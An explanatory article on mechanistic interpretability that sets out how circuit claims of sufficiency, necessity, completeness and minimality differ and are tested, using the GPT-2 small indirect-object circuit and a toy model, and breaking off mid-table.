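# Sufficiency, necessity, completeness and minimality: what a claim about a neural circuit asserts and how each part is tested

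## Circuits, knockouts and the indirect-object task

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. Training produces a very large set of numbers but no description of what they do, so researchers take the network apart to write that description. One thing they report finding is a circuit, a set of components that they say produces a particular behavior.

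A claim about a circuit is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers test it by switching off parts of the network and measuring how the behavior changes. Other people then build on the result. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library with modules that use a circuit already found in a model to prune, edit or fine-tune that model. How well these changes work depends on how accurate the claim about the circuit is.

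Much of the vocabulary for these claims, and the example nearly everyone uses, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

### A transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

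The residual stream is a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token position (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and updates between input and output. It begins as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and the layers affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it.

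Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are the two kinds of component that add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the tokens up to that point (it "attends" to some more than others), reads from the stream at the tokens with high weight, and writes the result at the current position. An MLP layer transforms the information already at a single position. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs separately, so a researcher can treat each head as a unit. GPT-2 small has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), 12 MLP layers and 124 million parameters in all, according to He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*.

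Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component is the original encoding plus the outputs of all earlier components. This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. A circuit is a part of this graph. The word first applied to graphs whose nodes were features, meaning properties of the input that the network encodes. As Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, later work extended it to graphs of heads and MLP layers. Here M stands for the whole model and C for the circuit.

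Researchers choose what counts as a node, and their choice affects what a circuit claim covers. Wang and colleagues used attention heads at particular token positions as nodes. Their circuit has 26 heads, most of them included at only one position, so it contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They left the MLP layers running throughout. Switching off any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but switching off all the layers after the first together left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore work with every MLP layer in the model, and the explanation does not cover what those layers contribute.

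### The task

The task that Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. John, whose name occurs twice, is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates, using names from a list of 100 and putting the opening pair in either order. All the names, places and objects are one token long, which keeps the positions aligned from sentence to sentence.

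The logit difference measures performance on the task. It is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, so it is positive when the model scores Mary above John. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

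However, the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. Much of the rest must have gone to words other than Mary and John. The logit difference only compares the two names with each other, so it shows almost nothing about how likely the model is to predict either one.

### Knockouts

Knocking out a component means running the model with that component's output replaced by a value that carries no information about the task. The difficult part is choosing that value.

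Zero is not a neutral replacement for a component's output, even though using it amounts to deleting the component. Suppose that a head's output, along one direction in the stream, always lies between 9 and 11, and that later layers have adjusted in training to a value of about 10. All the information is in the variation of one unit either way. Setting the output to zero removes that variation, but it also shifts the stream by about ten units, far outside the range the later layers were trained on, and the damage may come entirely from the shift. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. The problem is now widely known, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses zeros for its main experiments, repeats them with averages for this reason.

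Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its mean over a set of reference sentences, which erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Averaging over the task sentences themselves would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which is true of every task sentence and is most of what a model needs to solve the task. So they built the reference set by filling the same templates with three unrelated names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", in which no name repeats and there is no single right answer.

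They also took the mean separately for each template. The sixth token may be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, so an average over both would mix grammatical roles as well as names. After this knockout, a head still contributes the constant information that a name belongs at that position, but no longer which name.

Changing the replacement value changes what the test establishes. Miller and colleagues point out that a circuit tested with zeros has to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, whereas testing with these averages takes that mechanism as given.

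### The score F

Let X be a task sentence and let C(X) be the logits that the model produces on X when everything outside C is knocked out. Write f(C(X); X) for the logit difference in that run. The score of the circuit is the average over task sentences:

F(C) = average over X of f(C(X); X)

F(M) is the same average with nothing knocked out, which is 3.56 for GPT-2 small. If K is a set of components, F(M \ K), read "M without K", is the average when only K is knocked out. This experiment removes only a few heads, while the one for F(C) removes all but a few.

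A made-up case with three sentences shows the arithmetic. The entries are logit differences.

| Sentence | Whole model M | Circuit C alone | Model without K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Average | F(M) = 4 | F(C) = 3 | F(M \ K) = 1 |

The circuit alone keeps three quarters of the model's score. It matches the model exactly on the second sentence and falls short on the other two, which the average does not show. Knocking out K lowers the model's score by three points out of four, and on the third sentence it makes the model score the wrong name above the right one. Combining the two operations gives F(C \ K), the score when K, a part of C, is knocked out along with everything outside C.

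### The proposed algorithm and the 26 heads

Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit carries out a procedure simple enough to state in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They found the heads by working backward from the output. Their method, path patching, replaces what one head sends directly to a chosen destination with what it would have sent on the matching three-name sentence, and records how far the logit difference falls. With the logits as the destination, a few late heads stood out. They then made those heads the destination to find what fed them, and repeated this process toward the input. They grouped the heads they found into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, both counted from zero, and "end" is the last token of the prompt, where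 the model has to produce the name.

| Class | Heads | Position | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token (2) | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | Record there that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate token (3) | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and mark the name as a repeat |
| Induction (4) | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Mark the same repeat by way of the previous token heads' record |
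| S-inhibition (4) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | end | Carry the mark to the end and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover (3) | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | end | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover (2) | 10.7, 11.10 | end | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover (8) | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | end | Do little normally; take over when the name movers are knocked out |

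The evidence is best for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues simulated what each one would write if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also tested the S-inhibition heads directly, replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the first two names had changed places. The heads then pointed to the wrong position while still carrying the right name to avoid. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, and the model now tended to answer "John", so the position of the repeated name evidently matters more than its identity. The evidence is weaker for the duplicate token and induction heads, for which Wang and colleagues list checks that they had no time to make.

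The negative name movers were a surprise because they lower the model's score for the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces the training loss when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a more specific account, in which the heads lower the score of a token that the model is already likely to predict.

The backup class is the most loosely defined of the seven. Wang and colleagues discovered it when they knocked out all three name movers and the model still did the task. They then kept the eight strongest heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. The total of 26 heads therefore depends partly on the choice of threshold. It is also open to dispute whether these heads are really backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*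 (2026) attributes the backup effect to a coupling between heads that is already active in the intact model.

Some evidence for the algorithm does not depend on knockouts. If the model picks out Mary because only John's name repeats, repeating Mary's name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model scored John above Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. As a control, they mentioned John a third time in the same place instead, and the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

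### A standard test case

Researchers still use the GPT-2 small circuit, although the model was modest even in 2022 and no longer attracts interest for its own sake. Miller and colleagues called the circuit the most studied in any language model. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) includes the task. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) evaluates a new way of grouping heads by comparing the groups with the published classes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used this circuit and five others to grade an AI agent that explains what components do. They warn that the model behind the agent appeared to have memorized the published findings for at least one of the tasks.

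Standard does not mean settled. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, take the 26 heads as their reference circuit and find that it misses most of the model's mistakes. He and colleagues, who intervene on the heads in a different way, need only three of them to carry the answer. Neither result makes much sense until one knows what "this is the circuit" was supposed to assert, and the phrase can carry any of four claims, each of which answers a different question:

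1. Sufficiency: if these components run alone, with everything else knocked out, does the model still do the task about as well?
2. Necessity: if these components are knocked out and everything else is left intact, does the model get worse at the task?
3. Completeness: does anything outside the set also help to produce the behavior?
4. Minimality: could any component in the set be dropped without loss?

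## Four claims about a set of components, and how they come apart

Each of the four questions can be restated as a claim about the score F. The claims are easiest to tell apart in a small invented model, where a reader can work out every score by hand.

### A model with two routes

The model has five components: a, b, c, d and e. It does its task whenever a and b are both working, or c and d are both working. Component e runs like the others, but nothing depends on it. F(K) is 1 if the model does the task with only the components in K working, and 0 if it does not. So F(M) = 1 for the whole model M, and F(∅) = 0. F({a, b, e}) is 1 because the set contains both a and b, while F({a, d, e}) is 0 because it contains only one component from each pair.

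Wang and colleagues used nearly the same example to motivate their criteria. In their version, two identical chains of components run side by side, and the model succeeds if either chain produces the answer. They had the backup name movers in mind.

### The claims as formulas

A circuit C is sufficient if it scores about the same alone as the whole model does:

|F(M) − F(C)| is small.

Most papers call this faithfulness. Testing it takes one comparison and no search. Because the test uses the absolute difference, a circuit that does much better than the model also fails. This could happen if C left out heads that make the right answer less likely. In the toy model, {a, b} is sufficient because F({a, b}) = 1. The set {a, c} is not sufficient, since it contains only half of each route and F({a, c}) = 0.

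Necessity has two versions, depending on whether one knocks out a single component v or the whole set:

F(M \ {v}) is low (v is individually necessary);

F(M \ C) is low (C is jointly necessary).

"Low" here means far below F(M), and ideally close to F(∅). No component of the toy model is individually necessary, because removing a leaves c and d, and removing c leaves a and b. Testing the five components one at a time would give a score of 1 every time and reveal no cause of the behavior. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research is prone to this error. Most of its causal methods rely on the assumption that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. When two causes are each enough for the effect, it would still have happened if either one had been absent, so the methods miss both.

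Knocking out sets of components gives more varied results. Knocking out {a, b} leaves the route through c and d intact, and the model still scores 1, so {a, b} is not jointly necessary. Knocking out {a, c} breaks both routes and the score falls to 0, so {a, c} is jointly necessary.

Completeness compares the circuit with the model under many different knockouts:

for every K ⊆ C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small.

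K is any selection of the circuit's components, including none or all of them. The test removes K from both the circuit and the model and checks that they still behave alike. The circuit then has only its own remaining components, while the model also has everything outside the circuit. A large gap between their scores therefore means that components outside the circuit affect the result. For {a, b}, let K be {a}. The circuit is left with b and scores 0, while the model is left with b, c, d and e and scores 1, so {a, b} is incomplete. For {a, b, c, d}, the only component outside the circuit is e, which makes no difference, so the gap is 0 for every K.

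The last formula is the version of minimality that Wang and colleagues proposed, called conditional minimality here:

for every v in C there is some K ⊆ C \ {v} such that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

A circuit is minimal in this sense if, for each component v, you can first knock out some set K of its other components so that knocking out v as well makes a large difference to the score. K can be empty, in which case the test is whether removing v alone changes the score. An empty K is enough for both components of {a, b}. In {a, b, c, d}, removing a alone changes nothing. But with K = {c}, the circuit starts with a, b and d and scores 1, and removing a lowers the score to 0. The same reasoning works for the other three components, so the circuit passes. The set of all five components fails because removing e never makes a large difference, whichever K is chosen. Other papers use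 "minimality" for other tests, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four strengths of it.

Completeness is a claim about every K, so a single K with a large gap refutes it. Proving it would mean trying every K, and a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Conditional minimality requires only some K, so one well-chosen K is enough to show that a component passes, but showing that it fails means ruling out every K. None of the formulas includes a threshold. The toy model doesn't need one because its gaps are always 0 or 1, but in a real network researchers have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

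### Four sets compared

| Set C | F(C) | F(M \ C) | Sufficient? | Jointly necessary? | Complete? | Conditionally minimal? | Can a part go without lowering F(C)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| {a, c} | 0 | 0 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes (F(C) is already 0) |
| {a, b, c, d} | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {a, b, c, d, e} | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

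The set {a, c} is the most likely to mislead. Its components belong to different routes and cannot produce the behavior together, but knocking out both makes the behavior vanish, so a researcher might report having found the circuit.

This can happen in real models too. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. It follows the common practice of also scoring each circuit's complement, meaning all the edges outside it. The complements scored low whichever method had found the circuit, although the circuits differed in quality. The paper's explanation is that when a circuit and its complement both score low, neither is a working combination by itself. In the toy model, {a, c} and its complement {b, d, e} both score 0. A low-scoring complement is therefore evidence that the circuit is jointly necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

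*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which the two properties led to sets of very different sizes. The experiment ranked the edges of four language models by their estimated importance to a task, then knocked them out in that order, starting with the most important. Knocking out 20 edges brought the faithfulness score below 0.1 in every model, yet the sets of edges that could do the task alone were often large and spread out. The paper calls the top edges a "compact necessary core". These edges are jointly necessary, as {a, c} is, but the knockouts do not show that they could do any of the task alone.

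### Why redundancy sets completeness against smallness

Suppose a model has n separate routes to the right answer, each made of k components, and any one route is enough. The smallest sufficient set is a single route, with k components. The smallest jointly necessary set takes one component from each route, so it has n. A complete set needs all n × k. If a circuit C lacks one component of some route, let K be everything C contains from the other routes. With K removed from both, the model still has an intact route but C does not, so the gap is large. With three routes of five components each, the three sizes are 5, 3 and 15.

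If only one route through the network produces the behaviour, the smallest sufficient set is also complete. If there is more than one, any method that looks for the smallest set that preserves the score will keep only one route, so its result will be incomplete. Which route it keeps may depend on chance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, give this as a reason why circuit-finding methods return different circuits on different runs.

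Chen and colleagues also consider more complicated combinations of components, dividing a circuit into three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all of its inputs. In an OR gate, any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate the contributions of the inputs add up. The smallest sufficient set contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest jointly necessary set contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge from each AND gate.

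In their example, A1 and A2 feed an AND gate, A3 and A4 feed an OR gate, and the model adds the two results. The smallest sufficient set contains the edges from A1, A2 and either A3 or A4. The smallest jointly necessary set contains the edges from A3, A4 and either A1 or A2. The toy model above has two AND gates feeding an OR gate, so {a, b} is a smallest sufficient set and {a, c} is a smallest jointly necessary set. ADDER gates cause no conflict between sufficiency and necessity, because each input affects the output regardless of the other inputs.

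Hadad and colleagues prove a more general relation between the two kinds of set, which holds if adding components never makes a sufficient circuit insufficient. A smallest set that shares at least one component with every sufficient set is also a smallest set whose removal stops the behavior. Conversely, a smallest set that shares at least one component with every set whose removal stops the behavior is also a smallest sufficient set. In the toy model, the smallest sets that overlap with both routes have one component from each, so they are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. The smallest sets that overlap with all four of these are the original routes, {a, b} and {c, d}.

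Whether the complete set is the better one to report depends on what the circuit is for. The set {a, b} is enough for someone who wants a small working copy of the behavior, but someone who wants to remove the behavior from the model has to disable both routes, and an account that mentioned only one would badly mislead them. Wang and colleagues wanted both in the explanation because the model uses both. Niels and Iván, who analyzed the three criteria during a research training program, are less sure about backup heads. They note that only a circuit with all the backup heads can score well on completeness, and they call this a debatable design decision.

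### Which claims follow from which

Completeness entails sufficiency and, if F(∅) is low, joint necessity. When K is empty, the formula for completeness becomes the formula for sufficiency. When K is the whole of C, it becomes |F(∅) − F(M \ C)|. If that gap is small and the model fails with everything knocked out, then it also fails with only C knocked out, so C is jointly necessary.

Niels and Iván regard the first entailment as a defect. A circuit that is not sufficient is automatically incomplete, so calling it incomplete adds no information. The label also doesn't show whether to add or remove components, although the word "incomplete" suggests adding them.

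A circuit can pass the two easier tests, sufficiency and joint necessity, without being complete. The set {a, b, c} scores 1 alone, and the model without it has only d and e and scores 0. But when K = {a} is removed from both, the circuit has only b and c and fails, while the model still has c and d and succeeds. The circuit is incomplete because it lacks d, which the model can use. It is not conditionally minimal either, because c can do nothing without d.

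Completeness and conditional minimality are independent. In the table, {a, b} is conditionally minimal but incomplete, and the set of all five components is complete but not conditionally minimal. When scores can take values between 0 and 1, a conditionally minimal circuit need not be sufficient. Niels and Iván describe a model with two subtasks, each worth half the score. Component A does one, and either B1 or B2 can do the other. The circuit {B1, B2} scores only 0.5, but it is conditionally minimal because removing either component lowers the score once the other is gone.

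A circuit can pass every test in the table and still be larger than it needs to be. The set {a, b, c, d} passes them all, yet half of it can be removed without lowering the score. Its size can be defended because removing a route would make the set incomplete. Niels and Iván give an example where that defense doesn't apply. In their example, component A does the task perfectly. Two other components always output −1 and +1, and the model adds all three outputs. The two constants cancel, but setting only one of them to zero makes the sum wrong and reduces the score to 0. The full set of three is sufficient, complete and conditionally minimal, and so is A alone.

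The same example shows that individual necessity does not entail joint necessity. Knocking out either the −1 component or the +1 component ruins the model, but knocking out both does no harm. This result depends on replacing the outputs with zeros. If the two outputs are also constant over the reference sentences, replacing them with their averages changes nothing, and both components are as idle as e.

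These cases can arise because adding a component sometimes lowers the score. If that never happened, any set containing an individually necessary component would be jointly necessary, and that component would belong to every sufficient circuit. Researchers cannot assume either implication holds in GPT-2 small, because its negative name movers lower the logit difference.

### Component a as an INUS condition

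Component a is neither necessary nor sufficient for the toy model's success, yet it clearly has more to do with that success than e. It is what J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, called an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In Mackie's example, investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. But together with other conditions, including the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, it was sufficient, and those other conditions would not have been enough without it.

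In Mackie's formal definition, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. The toy model fits this definition, with component a as A, b as X, "c and d" as Y and success as P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) sets out the limiting cases. A is necessary if there is no alternative Y, and sufficient if it needs no partner X. Mackie's phrase "at least an INUS condition" covers these cases as well.

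Conditional minimality is closely related to this idea. Suppose that scores are only 0 or 1 and that adding components never hurts. If C \ K succeeds but fails when v is also removed, then C \ K is a sufficient set and v is a necessary part of it. A conditionally minimal circuit is then one in which every component is at least an INUS condition. Knocking out K removes the other routes and so reveals the contribution of v. The encyclopedia also describes a similar test used by lawyers, in which a cause is a necessary element of some set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

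For an INUS condition to have caused the result on a particular occasion, Mackie also requires that no other sufficient condition was present. The intact toy model does not meet this requirement, because both routes are working. Mackie compares such cases to a man shot by a firing squad, with two bullets passing through his heart at once. The man would have lived if neither bullet had hit him, but each is redundant given the other, and people hesitate to say that either one caused his death.

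Now suppose that c and d do nothing while a and b are working, and take over only when the first route fails. Wang and colleagues describe the backup name movers this way. In another of Mackie's cases, which is similar, a man is certain to have a fatal stroke but dies of a heart attack first. The cause of death is the heart attack, not whatever would have brought on the stroke. By the same reasoning, a and b cause the intact model's success, and c and d do not.

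However, every score in the table is the same in both versions of the toy model, so no criterion built only from F can distinguish two routes that run together from one route with a spare. Telling them apart requires looking at what c and d output in the intact model. This also makes completeness a debatable requirement for backup heads, because it includes components for what they would do after damage, whether or not they do anything in the intact model.

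### Intervening inside or outside the circuit

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post by the pseudonymous author unruly abstractions, sorts such claims differently, by whether the experimenter intervenes inside or outside the circuit. It uses activations (the values that components output) from two runs, a clean one on an ordinary input and a corrupted one on an altered input. Two of its tests replace activations inside the circuit. The circuit is sufficient if inserting its clean activations into the corrupted run restores the behavior, and necessary if inserting its corrupted activations into the clean run destroys the behavior.

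The other two tests intervene on everything outside the circuit. The circuit is not complete if the rest of the model can restore the behavior, and it is not independent if corrupting the rest destroys the behavior. In an experiment on a toy network, several candidate circuits had perfect scores on both tests that intervene inside the circuit, but a single candidate scored highest on both tests that intervene outside it. Versions of that candidate with the same nodes but different edges all scored the same, so the tests could not distinguish between them.

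The post's version of completeness is weaker than the property defined above. The set {a, c} would pass, because b, d and e cannot do the task by themselves. This is in effect joint necessity, and other work also calls it completeness. Chen and colleagues do so deliberately, because researchers can only sample the possible sets K, and too small a sample gives unreliable results. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a complete circuit as one whose knockout does as much harm as knocking out every component under consideration. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the heading "Circuit Completeness (Necessity)" for results in which knocking out the circuit reduced accuracy to 0.0% for 69 of 75 circuits and to 0.44% for the other six. These results are very strong evidence of joint necessity, but {a, c} would do just as well on the same test.

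## Working out which claims a written circuit account makes

Few papers state their claims as formulas, and different papers use the same name for different criteria. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it does the task about as well as the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is also necessary. They measure completeness as the proportion of prompts on which intervening on the circuit makes a noticeable difference, which differs from both of the other tests with that name. By this measure, {a, b} in the toy model would score 0% because knocking it out never makes a difference, while {a, c} would score 100% even though it cannot do the task.

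It is safer to ignore the labels and work from the sentences:

1. Mark every word that attributes an effect to components, such as "performs", "relies on" or "copies".
2. Decide which of the four claims the word makes, if any.
3. Fill in what the sentence leaves out.

### A template for the missing details

Most claims of sufficiency and necessity fit one template:

*On [inputs], with [replacement value] in place of the outputs of [components] and with [other parts] running normally, the score stays within (or falls by more than) [tolerance].*

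For sufficiency, the components in the template are all those outside the circuit. For necessity, they are either a single component of the circuit or the whole circuit. A completeness claim compares two such runs for every choice of K, and a conditional minimality claim compares two runs for at least one choice of K.

It is easy to describe a circuit's inputs too broadly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that patching experiments support no conclusions about prompts outside the set tested, and show that the contrast between prompts limits what an experiment can find. If a researcher swaps activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", the experiment will find components that distinguish the two leaders but miss any that make the answer a country, because both prompts call for one. Calling the result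 "the circuit for naming a leader's country" would therefore be too broad.

Authors often give the other details only in a methods section or an appendix. A sentence such as "26 heads perform the task" omits the fact that every MLP layer was still running. It also gives no tolerance, so "perform the task" could describe a circuit that reaches 99% of the model's score or one that reaches 70%.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can matter by searching for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, each setting taken from a published implementation. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind that the EU's AI Act requires in the documentation of high-risk systems. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement. Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time, and the most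 common statement accounted for 41.1% of the total. The circuits behind the statements had a median overlap of 4%. Two analysts could therefore write the same sentence about "the circuit" and mean almost entirely different components.

### What common wordings assert

The table gives the most natural reading of some common wordings, together with a question that the wording leaves open.

| Wording | Claim | Question to ask |
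|---|---|---|
| "performs", "implements", "is enough for" | Sufficiency | How close does the circuit come to the model's score? |
| "relies on", "needs", "depends on" | Necessity | Is this about one component or the whole set? |
| "the mechanism", "end-to-end explanation", "fully accounts for" | Sufficiency and completeness, and often uniqueness | Did anyone look for a different set that passes the same tests? |
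| "consists of", "is made up of", "minimal" | Minimality | Which test of minimality? |
| "is responsible for", "underlies" | Sufficiency, joint necessity or both | Which experiment supports the sentence? |
| "contributes to", "plays a role in" | Weaker than any of the four | How large is the effect, and under which knockouts? |
| "uses" | None of the four exactly | What does the component do in the intact model? |
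| "copies", "detects", "inhibits" | A description of the component's role | What result would show the description to be wrong? |

Uniqueness means that no other set of components would pass the same tests. The four claims together do not imply it. In Niels and Iván's example with two components that cancel each other out, the full set of three and component A alone both pass the tests. Anyone who literally means "the" when calling either set "the circuit" needs a further argument for choosing that set.

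"Consists of" is in the table because a list of parts normally contains only real parts. Whether "circuit" alone implies this depends on the writer. Heimersheim and Nanda write that they typically do not claim to have found the smallest collection of components responsible for a behavior: "we only test that this collection is sufficient". In their survey, Barez and colleagues instead describe a whole line of circuit research as a search for minimal sets sufficient to reproduce a behavior. A reader who applies the survey's definition to a paper that uses the word as Heimersheim and Nanda do will wrongly assume that its authors tested for minimality.

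The phrase "the mechanism" causes the most trouble. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, discusses a typical case under the heading "Sufficient ≠ Necessary". Researchers change the activations of a set of components S, find that the model's average output changes, and report that S is "the mechanism" for the behavior. The paper objects that the phrase implies that S is necessary and unique. The experiment shows only that intervening on S is sufficient to shift the output, and other components might be able to produce the same behavior.

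Unlike in the table, "sufficient" here means that the intervention is enough to change the output, even if the components can't do the task on their own. In the toy model, knocking out {a, c} is sufficient to make the model fail, yet {a, c} scores 0 when it runs alone. Calling the components "the mechanism" can therefore go even further beyond the evidence than Joshi and colleagues suggest, because the experiment may not have tested sufficiency in the table's sense.

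They are also stricter than most writers about necessity. They treat it as a claim that the output on a particular prompt would have been different without S, which an average over many prompts does not establish. They add that the claim must specify what stays fixed when S changes. But a researcher can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with S knocked out, which is impossible with most systems that scientists study. Once someone has specified the replacement value and the parts left running, the rerun gives the answer for each prompt, so much of the dispute is about those two choices.

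### Why "uses" fits none of the four

A model can use a component without needing it. When both routes in the toy model are working, the model uses component a in the ordinary sense, because a's output goes into the answer, but removing a changes nothing. Similarly, the name movers in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output in the intact model, but knocking out all three reduces the logit difference by only 5%. Conversely, a backup head can belong to a complete circuit even though the intact model makes little use of it.

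The mismatch arises because "uses" describes the model as it normally runs, while all four tests alter it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of a method for splitting activations into simpler features, makes the same distinction. It reserves "mechanistic claim" for claims about the computation in the unmodified model and warns that an intervention can succeed through a path that this computation does not take.

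"The model uses head h" is best split into two claims about the intact model. The first is that the head's output varies with the relevant information on these inputs, and the second is that later components respond to that variation. Whether the model could perform the task without the head is a separate question.

### What a component does is a further claim

Circuit papers usually describe what each component does as well as which components matter. None of the four tests checks these descriptions, such as "Head 9.9 copies the name", because the score F takes only a set of components as input. If someone swapped the labels of heads 9.9 and 7.9, calling the name mover an S-inhibition head and the S-inhibition head a name mover, the account would be badly wrong. But F(C), F(M \ C) and F(C \ K) for every K would stay the same, and so would the verdicts on all four claims.

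Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, provide evidence that finding the right components and describing them correctly are separate achievements. They used 84 small transformers whose circuits are known because other researchers had trained each one to match a short program. They gave a language-model agent the correct circuit for each model and asked it to explain the components, 163 in all. The agent had to assign each component one of five general roles, such as "router" or "aggregator", and write a short description. It examined the component's activations, proposed a role, and tested it with interventions.

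The best of the four underlying models chose the right role for 79% of the components. Two of the four, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, also graded the written descriptions, and the lower grade counted. The highest score was 0.59 out of 1, for Gemini-3.1-Pro, which was grading its own descriptions. Every circuit was correct from the start, so all the errors were about roles. The agents were better at saying what a circuit as a whole computed, with a best score of 83%. An account can evidently identify the right components and the right overall computation but still be wrong about what individual components do.

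A test of a head's role has to produce a different result if the description of that role is wrong. Wang and colleagues tested roles this way when they simulated what the name movers would write and when they swapped position information in the S-inhibition heads. They also compared the name movers' attention with their output over 500 sentences. The more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

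*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which replaces an attention head with a short program that does what the description claims, then measures how the model performs. An English description cannot run in place of a head, so it first has to be written as a program.

A head's role also depends on the inputs. Induction heads are named for what they do on repeated sequences, which is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Wang and colleagues found that two of their induction heads behave this way on random repeated tokens. In the indirect-object circuit, however, other heads use the induction heads' output as a signal of where the repeated name is. "Predicts the next token in a repeated sequence" is therefore true of these induction heads in general but doesn't describe their role in this task.

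### The indirect-object abstract, line by line

The abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper is more careful than many, and readers can work out most of its claims by also reading the introduction.

The first phrase is "An explanation for how GPT-2 small performs a natural language task". The subject of "performs" is the model, so there is no claim yet about a circuit. In the next sentence, the explanation "encompasses 26 attention heads grouped into 7 main classes". "Encompasses" means that the explanation includes these heads, but not that every one of them matters. "Grouped into 7 main classes" is a claim about the heads' roles, because the classes are defined by what the heads do.

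Wang and colleagues then call the work the "largest end-to-end attempt at reverse-engineering a natural behavior" in a language model, as far as they know. Without the word "attempt", "end-to-end" would imply that the account covers everything from the input to the answer. They also name the three criteria in the abstract and write that these "support our explanation" but "also point to remaining gaps". Their final claim, that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible, is about the future of the field, and no test of this circuit could establish it.

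The introduction explains each criterion briefly, and the table restates these explanations using the template. In every row, the inputs are sentences from the 15 templates, the replacement value is the average over three-name sentences with the same template, and the MLP layers run normally.

| Original explanation | Claim | Explicit version |
|---|---|---|
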